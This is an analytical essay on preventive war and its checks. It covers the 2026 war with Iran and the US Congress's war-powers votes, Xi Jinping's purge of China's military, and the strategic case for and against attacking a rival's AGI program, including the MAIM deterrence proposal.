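*Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* argues that the war is part of a conflict that began years earlier, when Iran and the groups it armed started attacking Americans, so the United States did not need a new threat to justify each operation. It also argues that a threat is imminent if a state that waits would lose its last good opportunity to defend itself. The second argument removes most of the difference between preemptive and preventive war, since a government that starts a preventive war also believes its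 best opportunity is passing.

The facts fit even this loose definition poorly. Anderson points out that Israel and the United States had both said the strikes of June 2025 severely damaged Iran's nuclear and missile programs, so the danger should have been less urgent than before. Kelanic adds that the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified in March 2026 that Iran had neither rebuilt the damaged sites nor resumed enrichment. However, inspectors could no longer confirm where Iran kept its highly enriched uranium. Some officials also argued that Iran planned to hit American targets if Israel attacked, but in that case Israel's decision to attack would have created the imminent threat.

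Under American law, the administration could argue that stopping a nuclear program was an important interest and that an air campaign put few American troops at risk. Anderson accepts the first argument but thinks the scale of the operation and the obvious danger of a regional war pushed the second to its limit. Christopher Preble rejects the whole approach in Grieco, Preble and colleagues' *Experts React* (2026), calling the attack a "premeditated, preventive war" and arguing that the Constitution lets a president act alone only to repel sudden attacks.

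Preble's description seems mostly right. Trump also wanted to bring down Iran's government, but Rubio's explanation and the focus on missiles and nuclear facilities make prevention at least a leading motive. Like the 2003 Iraq war, this war therefore counts against the claim that democracies never start preventive wars, at least by V-Dem's coding.

### What Congress did about the war

| Date | Chamber | For and against limiting the president | State of the conflict |
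|---|---|---|---|
| June 27, 2025 | Senate | 47–53 | Ceasefire after the first strikes |
| March 2026 | House | 212–219 | First week of the new war |
| June 3 | House | 215–208 | Ceasefire with occasional strikes |
| June 23 | Senate | 50–48 | Six days after an interim agreement |
| July 23 | House | 214–208 | Renewed fighting |
| July 23 | Senate | 47–49 | Renewed fighting |

The House's March vote failed almost entirely along party lines. By June the war had become much less popular. Iran had nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. A ceasefire in early April had stopped most of the fighting, but the United States was blockading Iranian ports and the two sides still traded occasional strikes.

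In May, Republican leaders canceled a House vote they seemed likely to lose and sent members home early. The House passed the resolution on June 3 with four Republican votes, according to NHPR's *House passes war powers resolution directing Trump to end hostilities with Iran* (2026). One of the four, Brian Fitzpatrick, said that the 60 days had passed and that "you either follow the law or you change the law". No court had enforced the deadline, but it gave at least one Republican a reason to vote against the president.

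Few House members changed their minds between March and June. Votes for limiting the president rose by only 3, while votes against fell by 11 because fewer members voted. Absences also mattered in the Senate. On June 23, four Republicans and all but one Democrat voted for the resolution, while two Republicans were absent. If both had voted no, the resolution would have failed in a 50–50 tie. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that the White House made this point.

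Both chambers passed a concurrent resolution ordering Trump to end hostilities with Iran, the first time they had done this to any president. Trump called it "meaningless", and the White House said it had no legal force. Kim, Main and Rimmer report in *House rebukes Trump in vote to restrict his Iran war powers* that the Senate failed to advance a similar measure a day later.

The June majorities were also far too small to overcome a veto. An override would have required 282 of the 423 votes cast in the House, 67 more than the resolution received, and 66 of the 98 cast in the Senate, 16 more than it received.

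The White House said the 60-day limit didn't apply because the April ceasefire had ended hostilities after 38 days. But the interim agreement of June 17 collapsed about three weeks later, and the two sides resumed nightly attacks. If a ceasefire ends the 60-day period and new fighting starts another, a president could keep a war going by pausing before each deadline. Even a new period starting in early July would have ended in early September, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes in November. The administration could have argued that these strikes didn't amount to "hostilities", as the Obama administration did in 2011 about its limited air campaign in Libya.

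On July 23, a day after the bodies of four American service members returned home, the House again voted to halt the war, but the Senate did not. Pramila Jayapal, who sponsored the House resolution, thought some Republicans had deliberately missed the vote so they wouldn't have to defend a vote for the war in their districts. If she was right, they expected voters to punish them for supporting the war, but not enough to make them oppose Trump openly.

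### The midterm elections

On November 3, 2026, the Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. Business Standard reports that anger about the war and the higher fuel prices it caused helped the Democrats win. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the defeat. Trump acknowledged that the war had hurt his party but said he did not regret starting it.

The war was probably not the only cause of the Republicans' losses. The president's party lost House seats in 20 of the 22 midterm elections from 1938 to 2022, and the Republicans' House majority was so small that an ordinary midterm loss would have ended it. The Senate result is stronger evidence of the war's effect, because the Democrats needed a net gain of four seats there. But voters were also judging Trump's other policies, and Vance, who may run for president in 2028, has an interest in blaming the war, which was Trump's decision.

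Fuel prices probably did more political damage than American deaths. By late July, the war had killed at least 18 American service members and wounded more than 600, according to Kelanic. These losses are tiny compared with those in Vietnam or Iraq, which the Justice Department's lawyers had used as benchmarks for what counts as a war. But in the spring, The Jerusalem Post had already cited a poll in which a clear majority blamed Trump for rising gasoline prices. A legal test based mainly on danger to troops doesn't account for the higher fuel prices that most voters felt.

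The timing also hurt Trump, unlike George W. Bush in 2004. Eight months of fighting had shown voters that the promise of a short war was false. Because Trump could not run for a third term, voters punished his party but could not remove him.

On November 9, Trump told reporters that "Iran, militarily, is effectively over" and that further strikes wouldn't be necessary, although the United States remained "locked and loaded". He presented this as a favor to Iran's neighbors, several of which Iran had attacked, but the election six days earlier is a more likely reason for the timing. His statement did not end the conflict. Iranian state media had reported another American strike the night before, and Rubio had just called Iran's demands unrealistic. The next day, Iran's security chief told Washington to stop inventing news about "imaginary talks" (Euronews, *Trump says Iran war ‘effectively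 over’ as Tehran denies planned talks*, 2026).

### Which checks can stop an attack

The president can order an attack without the agreement of anyone outside the executive branch. The president's lawyers could object, but a former White House lawyer who defended the Libya operation concedes in Executive Functions' *Law and Process in the Iran Attack* that finding a justification can be "a rigged game". Allies can refuse to help. Britain reportedly denied the United States the use of its bases in February 2026, but the attack went ahead.

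The main restraint at this stage is the president's own estimate of the consequences. If he expects a long war, heavy losses or an oil shock, he has reason to hold back even if he knows Congress cannot stop him. This restraint depends on honest forecasts and on how much he cares about the next election. Trump apparently expected a quick victory, which would have removed most of the political danger. A president who could still seek re-election might have been more cautious with the same forecast.

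Once a war has begun, Congress can make it politically damaging for the president, and it can refuse funding without having to override a veto. The administration asked for $70 billion to replace munitions and pay for the war, and a majority in either chamber can refuse such a request. Congress can also attach limits to a defense bill that the president needs. Anderson suggests Congress might authorize a lawsuit, since courts are more likely to intervene when a president openly defies a law. The Democrats' new majorities make these steps easier from January 2027.

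These powers are better suited to ending a long war than to preventing a short strike. A bombing raid uses weapons that Congress has already paid for, and the reactor or laboratory may be destroyed before Congress can vote. Punishment after a limited attack matters mostly as a warning to the next president. That president can draw different lessons from the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026, because the first did Trump little political harm and the second helped his party lose Congress.

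## Party control of the Chinese military and Xi Jinping's purges

Xi Jinping, who has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, faces no opposition party that could win control of the legislature and cut off money for a war. China's constitution gives the National People's Congress the power to decide on war and peace, but the congress approves what the Party leadership has already decided. Only other senior Party members or the generals who would have to fight might be able to keep Xi from starting a war, and he has removed most of those generals since 2023.

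### How the Party commands the army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the army of the Chinese Communist Party, which commands it through the Central Military Commission (CMC). Xi chairs both the Party's commission and a state commission with the same name and normally the same members. In 2022 the CMC consisted of Xi and six generals.

Under the chairman responsibility system, the chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC) decides all major military questions. The state constitution has contained this rule since 1982, but under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, the CMC's vice chairmen had considerable power. Mulvenon's *The Yuan Stops Here* reports that Chinese military media later contrasted Xi's system with an earlier "vice-chairman" system.

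Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* describes how Xi put the rule into practice. The chairman must approve troop operations and senior officer appointments, and he signs every document issued in the CMC's name. The vice chairmen need his permission to hold formal meetings or leave Beijing to inspect troops. Xi also became commander in chief of the CMC's Joint Operations Command Center, which gives him a more direct line to the five regional theater commands.

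*Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (Lim, 2026) explains that lower down, the Party relies on political officers in units from the company level up. From the regiment level up, this officer is a political commissar with the same authority as the commander. A Party committee makes the unit's major decisions, including military ones, usually with the commissar as secretary and the commander as his deputy. In an emergency the commander can decide alone, but he must report to the committee afterward. The commissar also reports on the commander's performance to the commander's superior.

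These arrangements make it hard for officers to start a war on their own, as Japanese officers did in Manchuria in 1931, but they do little to help officers restrain the Party's leader, because the reports go to him.

The CMC's Discipline Inspection Commission investigates officers for corruption and disloyalty. No civilian auditors or police check its work, so the PLA largely investigates itself (Wuthnow 2026, *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*).

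### The purge from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Xi removed the leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles. Investigators then turned to the officers who bought the army's weapons. Li Shangfu, the defense minister and a former head of weapons procurement, disappeared from public view that August. In June 2024 the Party expelled him and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe, for taking bribes. LB.ua's *Колишніх топ-генералів Китаю виключили з партії* (2026) reports that both received suspended death sentences in May 2026.

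Miao Hua, the admiral who ran the CMC's political work department and so influenced promotions, disappeared from view in November 2024. He Weidong, a CMC vice chairman who had earlier led the theater command facing Taiwan, was last seen in public in March 2025. The Party expelled both on October 17, 2025, along with seven other officers, including Wang Houbin, whom Xi had put in charge of the Rocket Force after the first dismissals. Infobae's *Quiénes son los generales y funcionarios expulsados del Partido Comunista Chino* (2025) describes He Weidong as the first general serving on the CMC to be expelled since the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76. Zhang Shengmin, the chief discipline inspector, replaced him as vice chairman.

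On January 24, 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. Zhang had known Xi since childhood, and their fathers fought together in the 1940s. Both generals had combat experience, which is rare in an army that last fought a full-scale war in 1979. The Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of about two dozen members, approved their expulsion on September 21, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

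The Central Committee, which formally chooses the CMC, confirmed the decision at its Fifth Plenum on October 26–29. It announced 33 expulsions, a post-Mao record. Sixteen of those expelled were military officers, according to El País' *Xi Jinping refuerza la disciplina en el Partido Comunista de China*. The committee promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo but left five CMC seats empty, so only Zhang and Xi remain on the commission.

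Counts of purged officers differ because the Party announces only some cases. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military listed 43 officers purged between 2023 and December 2025. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) use a database from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, to count 101 generals and lieutenant generals purged or possibly purged from 2022 to February 2026. The Party had officially purged 36 of them, and the other 65 were missing or had failed to appear at important meetings. Taylor Fravel uses the same data in a CSIS essay collection, *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* (2026), to estimate that the purge has affected about 52 percent of the PLA's 176 most senior positions.

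Nearly two thirds of the larger count therefore rests on absences, which can mislead. Wang Qiang, who led the Central Theater Command, disappeared and later reappeared. But the Fifth Plenum gave some support to treating absences as signs of a purge. The officers it expelled included the former commanders of the Northern and Western theaters, who had both missed the previous year's plenum.

The Tribune's *Displeased by spotty obedience, Xi continues culling party leaders* (2026) reports that only two of the 44 officers elected as full members of the Central Committee in 2022 still hold their seats. The other 42 probably include officers who have disappeared without an announcement, since CSIS had confirmed 16 removals by February, and adding all 16 officers expelled in October would bring the total to only 32.

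### Delay or miscalculation

Many specialists expect the purge to make a large war less likely for a few years. Lin and colleagues examined 52 leading posts in February 2026 and found that 11 had permanent holders, 23 had acting ones and 12 appeared vacant. They found no information about the other six. New commanders would have trouble coordinating an invasion of Taiwan, which would involve several services and theater commands. Fravel adds that officers typically spend three to five years in a grade before promotion, so Xi can't quickly replace the generals with experienced people.

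China's military exercises provide some evidence that the purges caused disruption. In 2024 the PLA began large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of the events that angered Beijing. In 2025 it took 19 days to begin the April exercise and 12 to begin the December one. The April exercise was also smaller and poorly organized, whereas the December exercise went well, a week after Xi appointed a new theater commander. But these are only four exercises, and the government may have delayed some of them for political reasons. Routine military activity around Taiwan mostly stayed level or increased in 2025.

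The specialists disagree about operations short of an invasion. Fravel thinks the PLA's inexperienced leaders would also struggle with a blockade of Taiwan. Thomas Christensen, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks a blockade would be relatively easy and that Xi is probably confident the PLA could carry one out. He adds that Xi could call off a blockade and claim to have punished Taiwan, but could not present a failed invasion as a success.

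If Xi expects the new generals to make the PLA stronger, he has a reason to wait, as British leaders did in the 1930s. Wuthnow expects the next generation of commanders to be better educated and more confident. The purge could therefore delay a war but make one more likely in the 2030s.

Xi might also start a war by mistake because nobody dares to warn him. Christensen suggests that Zhang and other generals may have been purged partly because they doubted the PLA could meet Xi's goals for 2027, which reportedly include being ready to invade Taiwan. If so, their successors have a strong incentive to report only good news. In the CSIS collection, Wuthnow fears that new generals would be less able to resist the kind of optimism that led Putin to invade Ukraine.

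The number of advisers matters as well as their honesty. In the earlier example of an invasion plan, each adviser had a 60 percent chance of noticing that an unsound plan was unsound. With six frank generals, the chance that none of them objects is

0.4⁶ ≈ 0.004.

Suppose a plan is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each general, deciding independently, has a 40 percent chance of staying silent if it is unsound and always stays silent if it is sound. The chance that the plan is unsound is then 29 percent if one general is consulted and stays silent, and about 0.4 percent if six are consulted and all stay silent.

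Xi can also consult people outside the CMC. Snape argues that Xi's rules had weakened the commission's other members before he removed them, and that the rules include reporting channels meant to bring him accurate information. But officers who fear for their careers can file misleading reports through any channel. The evidence for this danger is mostly indirect, because nobody outside the leadership knows what Zhang told Xi or whether it contributed to Zhang's fall.

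### Strength or insecurity

Xi removed the country's most senior general, a family friend with his own standing in the army, without visible resistance. Neither Hu nor his predecessor, Jiang Zemin, could easily have done this. The closest precedent is the purge that began after the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. John Culver, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, recounts in the CSIS collection that senior commanders had for weeks resisted using troops against the protesters. By mid-1992, the leadership had replaced six of the seven regional commanders and cut the CMC from ten members to four. But two factions were fighting for control of the army in those years, and the one that began the purge lost, whereas no rival faction has openly challenged Xi.

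Those who see the purges as a sign of insecurity point out that Xi is now purging his own appointees. Lin and colleagues find that 29 of the 35 officers he promoted to full general or admiral from 2020 onward have been, or may have been, purged. Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri* quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who thinks the campaign will continue and expand depending on how secure Xi feels. The official charges also emphasize loyalty. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* reports that the Party accused Zhang and Liu of having "formed cliques and factions". But the Party would have reason to say this even if it were false, since the charge justifies removing a respected commander.

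Wuthnow tested the competing explanations against the careers of the 43 officers on the Pentagon's list. Only four had served in the 31st Group Army in Fujian province. He and Miao had both served there, and some analysts believe they led a clique from the province. Eighteen of the 43 had some career connection to He and ten to Miao, and few had notable ties to Zhang. The investigation later spread beyond the Rocket Force and weapons procurement, which accounted for 13 of the 15 officers purged before June 2024 but only four of the 25 purged afterward. Wuthnow concludes that Xi mainly wanted to clean up the army so that it would be ready to fight, although he thinks fear of a rival may help explain Zhang's fall.

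Career records are better evidence than rumors, but they show only who served together. Christensen calls the corruption charge against Zhang a "red herring", because every senior officer has paid bribes, taken them or tolerated them. If he is right, corruption explains why Xi could remove any general but not why he chose these ones. The reason may be poor performance, which would fit Wuthnow's account, or suspected disloyalty, which would fit the other account.

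The purge shows that Xi has the power to remove generals, but he may be removing them partly because he fears them. Wuthnow himself regards the campaign as a sign of Xi's limits, since officers kept taking bribes after earlier purges and repeated warnings.

It is unclear whether insecurity would make a leader more or less likely to go to war. Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders became more likely to start conflicts as their risk of forcible removal rose. But a leader who distrusts his generals has reason to avoid a war that would give them command of large forces and perhaps make one of them a hero.

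### Is China still a party-based regime?

Weeks generally classified China after 1976 as a machine, her term for a regime in which civilian insiders can punish the leader. China appears to have since moved a long way toward one-man rule, judging by the criteria Geddes and her co-authors use to measure personalism.

| Does the leader... | China under Xi |
|---|---|
| control appointments to high office? | Largely yes, and his approval is required for senior military posts |
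| choose the party's executive committee? | Probably, since his allies filled it in 2022 |
| only need that committee to approve his decisions? | Unknown, because it meets in secret |
| have a new party of his own? | No |
| control the security services? | Largely yes, and the armed police answer to the CMC |
| promote officers for loyalty? | Yes, but also for professional ability |
| purge officers without a proper trial? | Partly, since the Party punishes them first and military courts convict them later |
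| have new forces outside the army's command? | No |

Four of the answers are yes or probably yes. The two negative answers matter little, because a leader who controls the ruling party and the army hardly needs substitutes. Kou's *Xi Jinping in Command* similarly describes Party-army relations under Xi as the centralization of power in one civilian.

In 2018 the National People's Congress abolished the two-term limit for China's president. The presidency is largely ceremonial, and Xi's more important posts, Party leader and CMC chairman, never had such a limit. The change mattered mainly because it showed that he intended to stay. Hu had handed over all his posts after about ten years, but Xi began a third term as Party leader in 2022.

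Most observers expect Xi to receive a fourth term at the Party Congress in the second half of 2027, which would keep him in power until at least 2032. He has not made a civilian a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the post that has traditionally gone to the next leader. Senior officials can therefore no longer count on a regular change of leader. In a machine regime, such regular changes give officials a future that doesn't depend on the current leader.

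China now seems closer to what Weeks calls a boss regime, led by a civilian whom insiders cannot punish, than to a machine, where insiders can punish the leader. It still differs from Saddam Hussein's Iraq because Xi follows the Party's formal procedures, and because the Party, with more than 100 million members, could restore collective leadership after him, as the Soviet party did after Stalin.

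The 2027 congress should provide better evidence. If Xi fills the CMC with officers who owe their careers to him alone, China will look more like a personalist regime. A civilian vice chairman, or generals with other powerful patrons, would suggest that he still has to share power.

### China's use of force when it expected its position to worsen

In *Windows and War* (2006), Christensen, who later wrote about the purge, argues that Chinese leaders have often used force because they expected their position to worsen if they waited. They sometimes did so against much stronger opponents, hoping to change a political trend without having to win a decisive military victory.

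One example is China's entry into the Korean War in October 1950, as American-led forces advanced through North Korea toward the Chinese border. China had barely emerged from a civil war and had no nuclear weapons. Many of Mao's colleagues had doubts about fighting the United States, and Lin Biao, one of his best generals, opposed intervention. Mao argued that if American troops reached the Yalu River, China would have to keep a large army in its industrial northeast indefinitely, while the United States could choose when to attack. Chinese troops began crossing the river on October 19.

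Mao's argument for entering the Korean War was largely preventive, because it concerned what the United States could do later from bases in Korea. The historian Chen Jian gives more weight to Mao's revolutionary ambitions, including his wish to mobilize Chinese society and raise China's standing in Asia. Mao was already discussing intervention in August 1950, when North Korea was still winning, which makes it less likely that the American advance alone led him to intervene. But he was planning for a possible American victory, so he may have seen the danger early.

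In the 1960s the Soviet Union steadily enlarged its forces on the Chinese border. It invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 and claimed a right to intervene in other communist countries. On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island in the Ussuri River and killed about 30 of them. According to Christensen's theory, China attacked a stronger neighbor to discourage further pressure before its own position got worse. The historian Yang Kuisong emphasizes domestic politics instead. Mao wanted to rally the country after the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution, and a Party Congress was due to open in April. Both motives could have favored a small, dramatic clash that spring.

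The attack increased the pressure on China. Soviet troops retaliated within two weeks, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Chinese leaders were worried enough to leave Beijing in October. China had attacked to stop its position from getting worse, but the attack prompted a stronger rival to consider a preventive strike.

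A study of only wars and clashes can't show how often leaders saw the same danger and did nothing. In a 2007 article, Fravel avoided this problem by examining all 23 of China's territorial disputes since 1949. China used force in only six of them, usually when its ability to control the disputed land was declining. This supports a narrower version of Christensen's argument, but it concerns control of particular places. Leaders can also start a preventive war because of a rival's growing economy or weapons programs. China did not attack India's nuclear program, for example, although the two countries had fought a border war in 1962 and India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

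China's use of force doesn't clearly depend on personal rule either. Mao dominated the decisions to use force in 1950 and 1969, but China invaded Vietnam in 1979, when Weeks would classify it as a machine. China has not fought a full-scale war since, and its deadliest confrontation under Xi has been a border clash with India in 2020.

The size of an operation may matter more for judging the purge's effects. China sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to Korea, but the ambush of 1969 needed only a few hundred. A shortage of experienced generals would make a war like Korea much harder to run, but it would not prevent a small attack. Culver similarly thinks China could carry out a limited punishment of Taiwan without closely coordinated command. An inexperienced leadership would be in more trouble if the other side escalated, as the Soviet Union did in 1969.

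## Preventive action against an AI program and what leaders would have to believe

The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969. A government could one day consider a similar attack if it feared that a rival was about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. It might target the rival's data centers, where companies train and run AI systems on specialized chips. No government is known to have attacked an AI program for this reason, so researchers rely on the theory of preventive war and the history of nuclear weapons. They mostly treat the United States and China as single actors and don't examine who in each country would have to approve an attack.

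AGI could create a preventive motive because it might cause a large, rapid and lasting shift in power. A country with AGI could run many copies at once to do research, design weapons and break into computer networks. If some copies also improved the AI itself, a lead of a few months could grow before anyone caught up. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organization, told the Senate in March 2025 that the first country with AGI might suddenly gain a "decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). The commitment problem would keep that country from reassuring its rivals.

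### Four conditions for an attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine how continued progress toward AGI would affect the risk of war, without trying to predict whether AGI will arrive. They use four variables, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 430* (2025): the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of preventive measures, the costs of those measures, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

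The expected shift in power depends on what AI can do and how fast companies and armed forces adopt it. If they need ten years to put a new system to use, a rival has time to build its own. If AI speeds up its own development and the armed forces can use the results within months, the rival may expect never to catch up. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a reason to expect a smaller shift. A country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, and AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

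An attack also has to work. It achieves little if the rival can rebuild within months or has already copied its most advanced system to another site. The dangers include retaliation and a wider war.

Leaders would also have to expect the rival to use its advantage against them, by going to war or making demands they could not refuse. Britain gave way to the rising United States partly because it did not expect this. A government that expected a rival to use AGI mainly to get rich would have much less reason to attack.

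Burdette and Demelash conclude that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever builds it first. They still consider war unlikely. In both the working paper and its later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

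The four variables suggest why. A country that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, and may be able to use it to attack more effectively or to protect itself from retaliation. A country that is behind has to act on a forecast, possibly against a rival that is already stronger. The leading country is therefore more likely to attack, but it would still be acting on a fear of decline, because its advantage would shrink once its rival had AGI too.

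Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out that experts who convince leaders that AGI will transform the world may help them prepare for it, but may also make them more willing to attack.

### From export controls to air strikes

A government can slow a rival's AI program in many ways without bombing it. In October 2022, the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. Covert options include corrupting the data or software used to train a system, damaging a data center's cooling or power supply, and killing key researchers.

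The table gives rough judgments, since governments have little experience of using most of these measures against AI.

| Action | Likely delay | Visibility | Risk of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Gradual and hard to measure | Public | Mostly economic |
| Cyber sabotage | Weeks or months, unless repeated | Hidden at first | Low to moderate, probably also by cyberattack |
| Physical sabotage or assassination | Months | Deniable, but harder to hide | Moderate to high |
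| Strikes on data centers | Probably less than a year | Obvious | High |
| Strikes on data centers and chip factories | One year to several | Obvious | Very high, including nuclear war |

Strikes on data centers alone gain so little time because AI companies are adding computing power so quickly. Suppose a country has 100 units of it and doubles the total every year, to 200 and then 400. A strike destroys 90 of the first 100 units but leaves the chip factories and construction plans untouched. After one year the country has

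10 + 100 = 110

units, and after two years it has

10 + 100 + 200 = 310.

The AI program is about ten months behind schedule after the first year and less than five months behind after the second. The delay could be shorter if the government took over all the surviving computers and gave them to its leading AI project, which it might never have done without the attack.

Destroying the chip factories would prevent much of this recovery. Simulations of large attacks suggest delays of roughly one to five years, but the attacker would have to hit dozens of sites. The attacker would gain the most by striking early, before the rival had installed many chips, but the evidence that AGI was near would be weakest then.

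The choice between these actions depends heavily on what leaders believe. Suppose nuclear war would cost a country 1,000. A strike has a 50 percent chance of stopping the rival from winning the race to AGI and a 5 percent chance of causing nuclear war, so its expected cost is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. Sabotage has a 20 percent chance of stopping the rival and a 0.5 percent chance of causing nuclear war, for an expected cost of 5. If a leader thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the rival will otherwise win, and that this would cost his country 100, the strike gives him

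0.9 × 0.5 × 100 − 50 = −5

and sabotage gives him

0.9 × 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 13.

He chooses sabotage. Other beliefs lead to other choices.

| Chance that the rival wins | Cost of losing the race | Value of sabotage | Value of a strike | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 100 | −1 | −40 | Neither |
| 90 percent | 100 | 13 | −5 | Sabotage |
| 20 percent | 1,000 | 35 | 50 | Strike |
| 90 percent | 1,000 | 175 | 400 | Strike |

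A leader who thinks losing the AI race would be as bad as nuclear war will bomb a rival's program even if he considers losing unlikely. If he thinks his country could live with the result, he will not attack even when he is almost certain the rival will win. Burdette and Demelash similarly argue that leaders might risk an attack if they believed both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them and that force could prevent this without starting a general war.

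### How an AI program differs from a nuclear program

Governments can spot data centers by their size and electricity use, but they cannot easily tell whether the computers inside are training an advanced AI system or running an online store. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that nuclear technology needs distinctive facilities with few other uses, whereas military and civilian AI are often identical (in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, an essay collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House). A better training method may leave no outward sign. Nuclear programs can also mislead observers, as China's did before its 1964 test, but inspectors could at least weigh Iran's enriched uranium, and nobody has an equivalent measure for AGI.

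There is also no clear point at which a country has AGI. A nuclear program passes recognizable milestones, such as producing enough material for a bomb or testing one. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold for AGI unknown and "potentially unknowable". This could make leaders cautious, since they can always wait for better evidence, or it could make them act early for fear that the evidence will come too late. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* considers both effects possible. In the same collection of essays, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives is the main danger, and that faster, more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because he thinks fast competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety.

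The most important difference from Israel's bombing of nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran is that the United States and China have nuclear weapons, which those three countries did not have when they were attacked. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. Ukraine has repeatedly hit bases and refineries inside Russia, but it was already fighting for its survival. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 shows that data centers are easy to hit, but it is weak evidence of whether a government would bomb one in China or the United States in peacetime.

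James Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, argues in the collection that AGI will not change this mutual vulnerability. A country with AGI would have to find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or build a perfect defense against them, and it could not test either plan realistically beforehand. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a much richer and better-armed country could not safely invade its rival. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

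If Fearon is right, losing the race to AGI would be less bad than nuclear war, and a strike would be a mistake for both leaders in the example. But his 1995 theory allows for a preventive motive even without a threat of invasion. A country without AGI might keep its nuclear deterrent but still have to make concessions on trade or territory, which could be enough to justify sabotage.

Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe AGI can do, which may be wrong. A government that wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons could attack to prevent it. Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack: protect AI facilities so that it would fail, threaten retaliation, or offer the rival something that makes peace more attractive, such as shared technology. Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may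 not know whom to punish.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They argue that no great power would let a rival unilaterally build superintelligence, AI that exceeds people in all strategically important fields. Other countries would respond with cyberattacks on data centers, or even strikes on computing and energy facilities, according to Delaney's summary of their forecast in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Each country would expect this, so none would try to get far ahead. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

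*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage by rivals already partly deters states from seeking AI dominance, but that this deterrence needs support. It recommends that governments make clear how they would escalate from mild to severe measures, let rivals see enough of their data centers to rule out a secret project, and build the centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

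The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which both sides would recognize. Under MAIM, a government threatens to attack first over a rival's research, and the rival has to know how much research would provoke an attack. Without a clear threshold, it could provoke one by accident. The threat may also not be credible if an attack would delay the rival by only a year, or if the attacker fears nuclear retaliation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) also assesses MAIM and its policy implications.

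Supporters reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that countries will be tempted to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whether or not anyone proposes it, so it is better to make rules that account for the temptation. This is a good answer to critics who assume that the alternative is peace. It is less persuasive if leaders do not yet believe that losing the race would threaten their survival, because preparing to sabotage each other could help convince them that it would.

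Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to explain why sabotage is tempting. In his simplest model, the United States and China are both better off if neither sabotages than if both do, but each gains by sabotaging the other no matter what the other does. Suppose each gets 10 if neither sabotages and 4 if both do, and if only one does, it gets 12 and its victim gets 2. A country that sabotages gets 12 instead of 10 if its rival doesn't, and 4 instead of 2 if its rival does, so both sabotage and end up with 4. Root finds that wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes all make the rivalry worse.

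Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI or letting it spread to terrorists. In the example, suppose any sabotage increases these dangers and lowers each country's payoff by 3. A country that sabotages a peaceful rival now gets 9, less than the 10 it would get by leaving the rival alone. But against a hostile rival, sabotage is still better than restraint, with a payoff of 1 rather than −1. Each country will therefore cooperate only if it expects the other to do so.

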